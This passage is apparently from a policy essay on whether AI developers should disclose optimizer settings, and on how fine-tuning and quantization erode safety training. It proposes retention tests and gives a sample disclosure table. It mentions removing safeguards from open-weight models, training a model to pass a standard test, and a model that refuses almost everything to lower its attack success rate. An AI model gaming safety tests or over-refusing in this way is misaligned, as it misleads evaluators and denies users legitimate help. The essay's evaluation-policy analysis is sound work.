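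Some protection is also separate from the model's weights. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that safety instructions in the system prompt improved its responses on the company's website. Fable 5.1 also has classifiers, separate programs that block certain requests and stay the same when the model's weights change.

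The objection is much weaker for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them and remove outside safeguards, and for closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. Retesting also catches only the problems the tests cover. For example, tests of refusals alone would have missed most of the change in GPT-4o after training on insecure code.

However, that last example is an argument for broader tests. A list of optimizer settings would not have revealed the problem, because the copy trained on secure code behaved much better after similar training. The objection largely holds for a closed model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune, because only the developer will train the model further, and it already knows the settings.

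Reporting optimizer settings may help competitors, because good settings are expensive to find. Li, Gai and colleagues needed nearly 600 pretraining runs to compare just two optimizers on small models. A company that has worked out a schedule for a much larger model has a reason to keep it private.

Asking developers for less detail would partly address concerns about helping competitors. The name of a standard optimizer and the number format reveal little to a competitor, and they are among the facts users most need. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published their full schedules while competing with closed developers, so a business can disclose that much.

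The example of companies that release their weights only partly applies to closed developers, who would give up more by publishing their training recipe. A company that releases its weights has already given competitors the trained model, so the recipe adds less. Asking only for the optimizer's name doesn't always avoid the problem, because a company that had invented a better optimizer might consider even a general description secret.

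The effects of optimizer settings depend too much on the task and the data for readers to interpret the settings alone. Alssum and colleagues found that the same settings left refusals mostly intact after training on one harmless task but badly weakened them after another, so a list of settings could not have distinguished the two models. Even the direction of an effect can depend on context. For example, the ranking of AdamW and Muon reversed as the amount of pretraining data grew.

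A reader can still work out some useful limits from a complete list. Suppose that a developer reports a final safety-training stage of 600 steps with AdamW, with a learning rate that falls in a straight line from 10⁻⁵ to zero and a weight decay of 0.1:

```
sum of learning rates = 600 × ½ × 0.00001 = 0.003
shrinkage from weight decay = 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percent
```

The first line means that Adam could move a weight by roughly 0.003 at most, or 15 percent of a weight of 0.02. The second shows that weight decay had almost no effect. If the developer also reports keeping the weights in bf16 without master weights, the reader can tell that rounding erased the updates to every weight larger than about 0.004, since no step was larger than 0.00001. The safety training would have changed only the smaller weights, so the reader would have good reason to ask for more tests.

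The settings are useful for spotting mistakes, explaining a result and repeating an experiment, but they are a poor basis for ranking models by safety. None of this arithmetic predicts how often a model will refuse harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes it. A regulator that set a maximum learning rate, for example, would catch some harmless runs and miss harmful ones, because the effect depends so heavily on the data.

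**Most of the evidence comes from small models.** Few of the controlled comparisons use models with more than 8 billion weights, and many use models with fewer than 1 billion. Some effects also changed with model size. For example, Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that longer pretraining harmed a 1-billion-weight model but not a 7-billion-weight one.

Some of the findings, such as that rounding erases small updates, follow from arithmetic that is the same at any model size. Disclosure would also help supply the missing evidence on large models, because researchers could compare models trained with different settings without paying to pretrain them.

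But arithmetic about updates doesn't establish how much behavior a large model loses. Comparisons between released models would also be hard to interpret, since two companies' models differ in data, architecture and safety training as well as in optimizer. Such comparisons could suggest hypotheses, but testing them would still require controlled experiments. Asking developers to record the settings now is fair, since doing so takes almost no effort and nobody can reconstruct them reliably later. The evidence is too weak to justify penalties for choosing one optimizer over another.

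### Public settings, confidential settings or a retention test

A developer could publish its optimizer settings, show them only to evaluators or auditors, or leave them out and report how well the model's behavior persists after a standard round of fine-tuning.

| Option | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public settings | Users can match the optimizer, and researchers can repeat the training method | Reveals commercial details and doesn't predict how much a model will forget |
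| Confidential settings | An evaluator can look for mistakes and choose better tests | Users still don't learn which optimizer to use |
| Public retention test | Readers can compare how models behave after further training | The result depends on the chosen data and doesn't explain the cause |

Channels for confidential disclosure already exist. In Europe, the AI Office can request the relevant part of the documentation form. Companies also give outside evaluators special access before release. Anthropic lets them test different versions of a model, including some with and some without harmlessness training, and considers their results when deciding whether to launch. Companies could also give these evaluators a page of training settings.

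A page listing the training settings would help an evaluator decide what to test. If the developer had followed safety training with a long stage of coding practice that included no safety examples, the evaluator could test refusals on checkpoints from before and after that stage. If the settings showed a very low learning rate and no master weights, the evaluator could check how many weights had changed. Both checks need access to checkpoints, so an evaluator who can only send requests to the finished model can do little with the settings.

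Confidential disclosure also requires the public to trust the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence, and the evaluator to trust that the developer's list is accurate. Comparing the list with the training program's logs would be a better check than a signed statement from the developer.

A retention test measures the outcome people care about. In a reasonable version, the developer would fine-tune copies of the model on several harmless datasets, at several learning rates and with more than one random seed. For each run, the developer would report the gain on the new task, the change in general ability, the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests the model refuses. The last figure matters because a model could achieve a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything.

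The test would require little computation for a company that can pretrain a large model. Testing every combination of three datasets, four learning rates and three seeds takes 36 runs. If each run makes one pass through 10,000 examples of 500 tokens, the test processes 180 million tokens, about 0.001 percent of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. Generating and grading the answers would take more computation, and engineers would also have to spend time on the test.

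The number of test prompts limits how precise the result is. With 520 harmful requests, as in AdvBench, a measured attack success rate of 5 percent has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With 100 requests, the margin is more than 4 points. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty, so a developer should report each run and not only the average.

The test still needs some settings. If every developer had to run it with AdamW, a model pretrained with Muon might look worse than it would if users fine-tuned it with Muon. The AdamW result is still informative because many users will choose AdamW by default, but a fair comparison would also include the pretraining optimizer, which the developer would then have to name.

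The choice of data is a harder problem. The model that Alssum and colleagues studied would have looked fairly safe in a test based on classifying movie reviews and fragile in one based on school math. Once a test becomes standard, developers can also train their models to pass it. A model might then keep its refusals after fine-tuning on the three public datasets but lose them after fine-tuning on a fourth. An evaluator could reduce this problem by keeping some datasets secret, if the developer let them fine-tune the model.

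The best option depends on who can train the model further. For an open-weight model, the developer should publish the settings, since users need some of them and the developer has already given up control of the weights. It should also publish the results of a retention test, because most users won't have time to run one.

If a closed developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers usually can't choose the optimizer, so its name is of little use to them. A retention test on the service would be more useful. If a closed developer doesn't allow fine-tuning, it is enough for most purposes that the developer discloses optimizer details to an evaluator in confidence and publicly tests each version in the number format that customers use.

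### A sample disclosure

The table below is for an invented open-weight model. The ratings rate the strength of the evidence that a setting affects retention, not how much it affects new learning. "Strong" means that several experiments, including some on models of 7 billion weights or more, found a clear effect. "Moderate" means that controlled experiments found an effect but were mostly small or gave mixed results. "Weak" means that the few relevant tests found little effect or did not measure retention directly.

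Replay and the released number format are not optimizer settings, but the table includes them because both can change retention enough to hide the effects of those settings. The ratings for optimizer type, optimizer state and master weights are not based on tests of refusals.

| Field | Sample entry | Evidence that it affects retention |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining optimizer | Muon for hidden weight matrices, AdamW for the rest; software version and step adjustment attached | Moderate: a matching optimizer usually forgets less, but results for Muon-pretrained models conflict |
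| Pretraining schedule | Peak rate 3 × 10⁻⁴, constant until the last 10 percent, then a straight-line decay to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Moderate: higher peaks and shorter decays reduced forgetting in small models |
| Pretraining weight decay | 0.1, separate from the gradient; none on embeddings | Weak: experiments mainly measured new learning |
| Safety-training optimizer | Same as in pretraining | Moderate for general abilities; untested for refusals |
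| Safety-training learning rate, batch size and steps | Peak rate 10⁻⁵, 64 examples per batch, 600 steps | Strong: affects both general abilities and refusals |
| Safety-training weight decay | None | Weak: little effect in short runs |
| Optimizer state between stages | Reset, followed by 50 warmup steps | Weak: little effect in the one long run that tested it |
| Number format during training | bf16 with 32-bit master weights | Weak: rounding clearly erases small updates, but its effect on forgetting is unknown |
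| Old data mixed into later stages | 5 percent general text and 2 percent safety examples | Strong: replay greatly reduced forgetting, and stored safety examples protected refusals |
| Released number formats | 16-bit and 4-bit; all safety tests repeated on both | Strong for unlearned knowledge, which 4-bit quantization can restore; little evidence for refusals |
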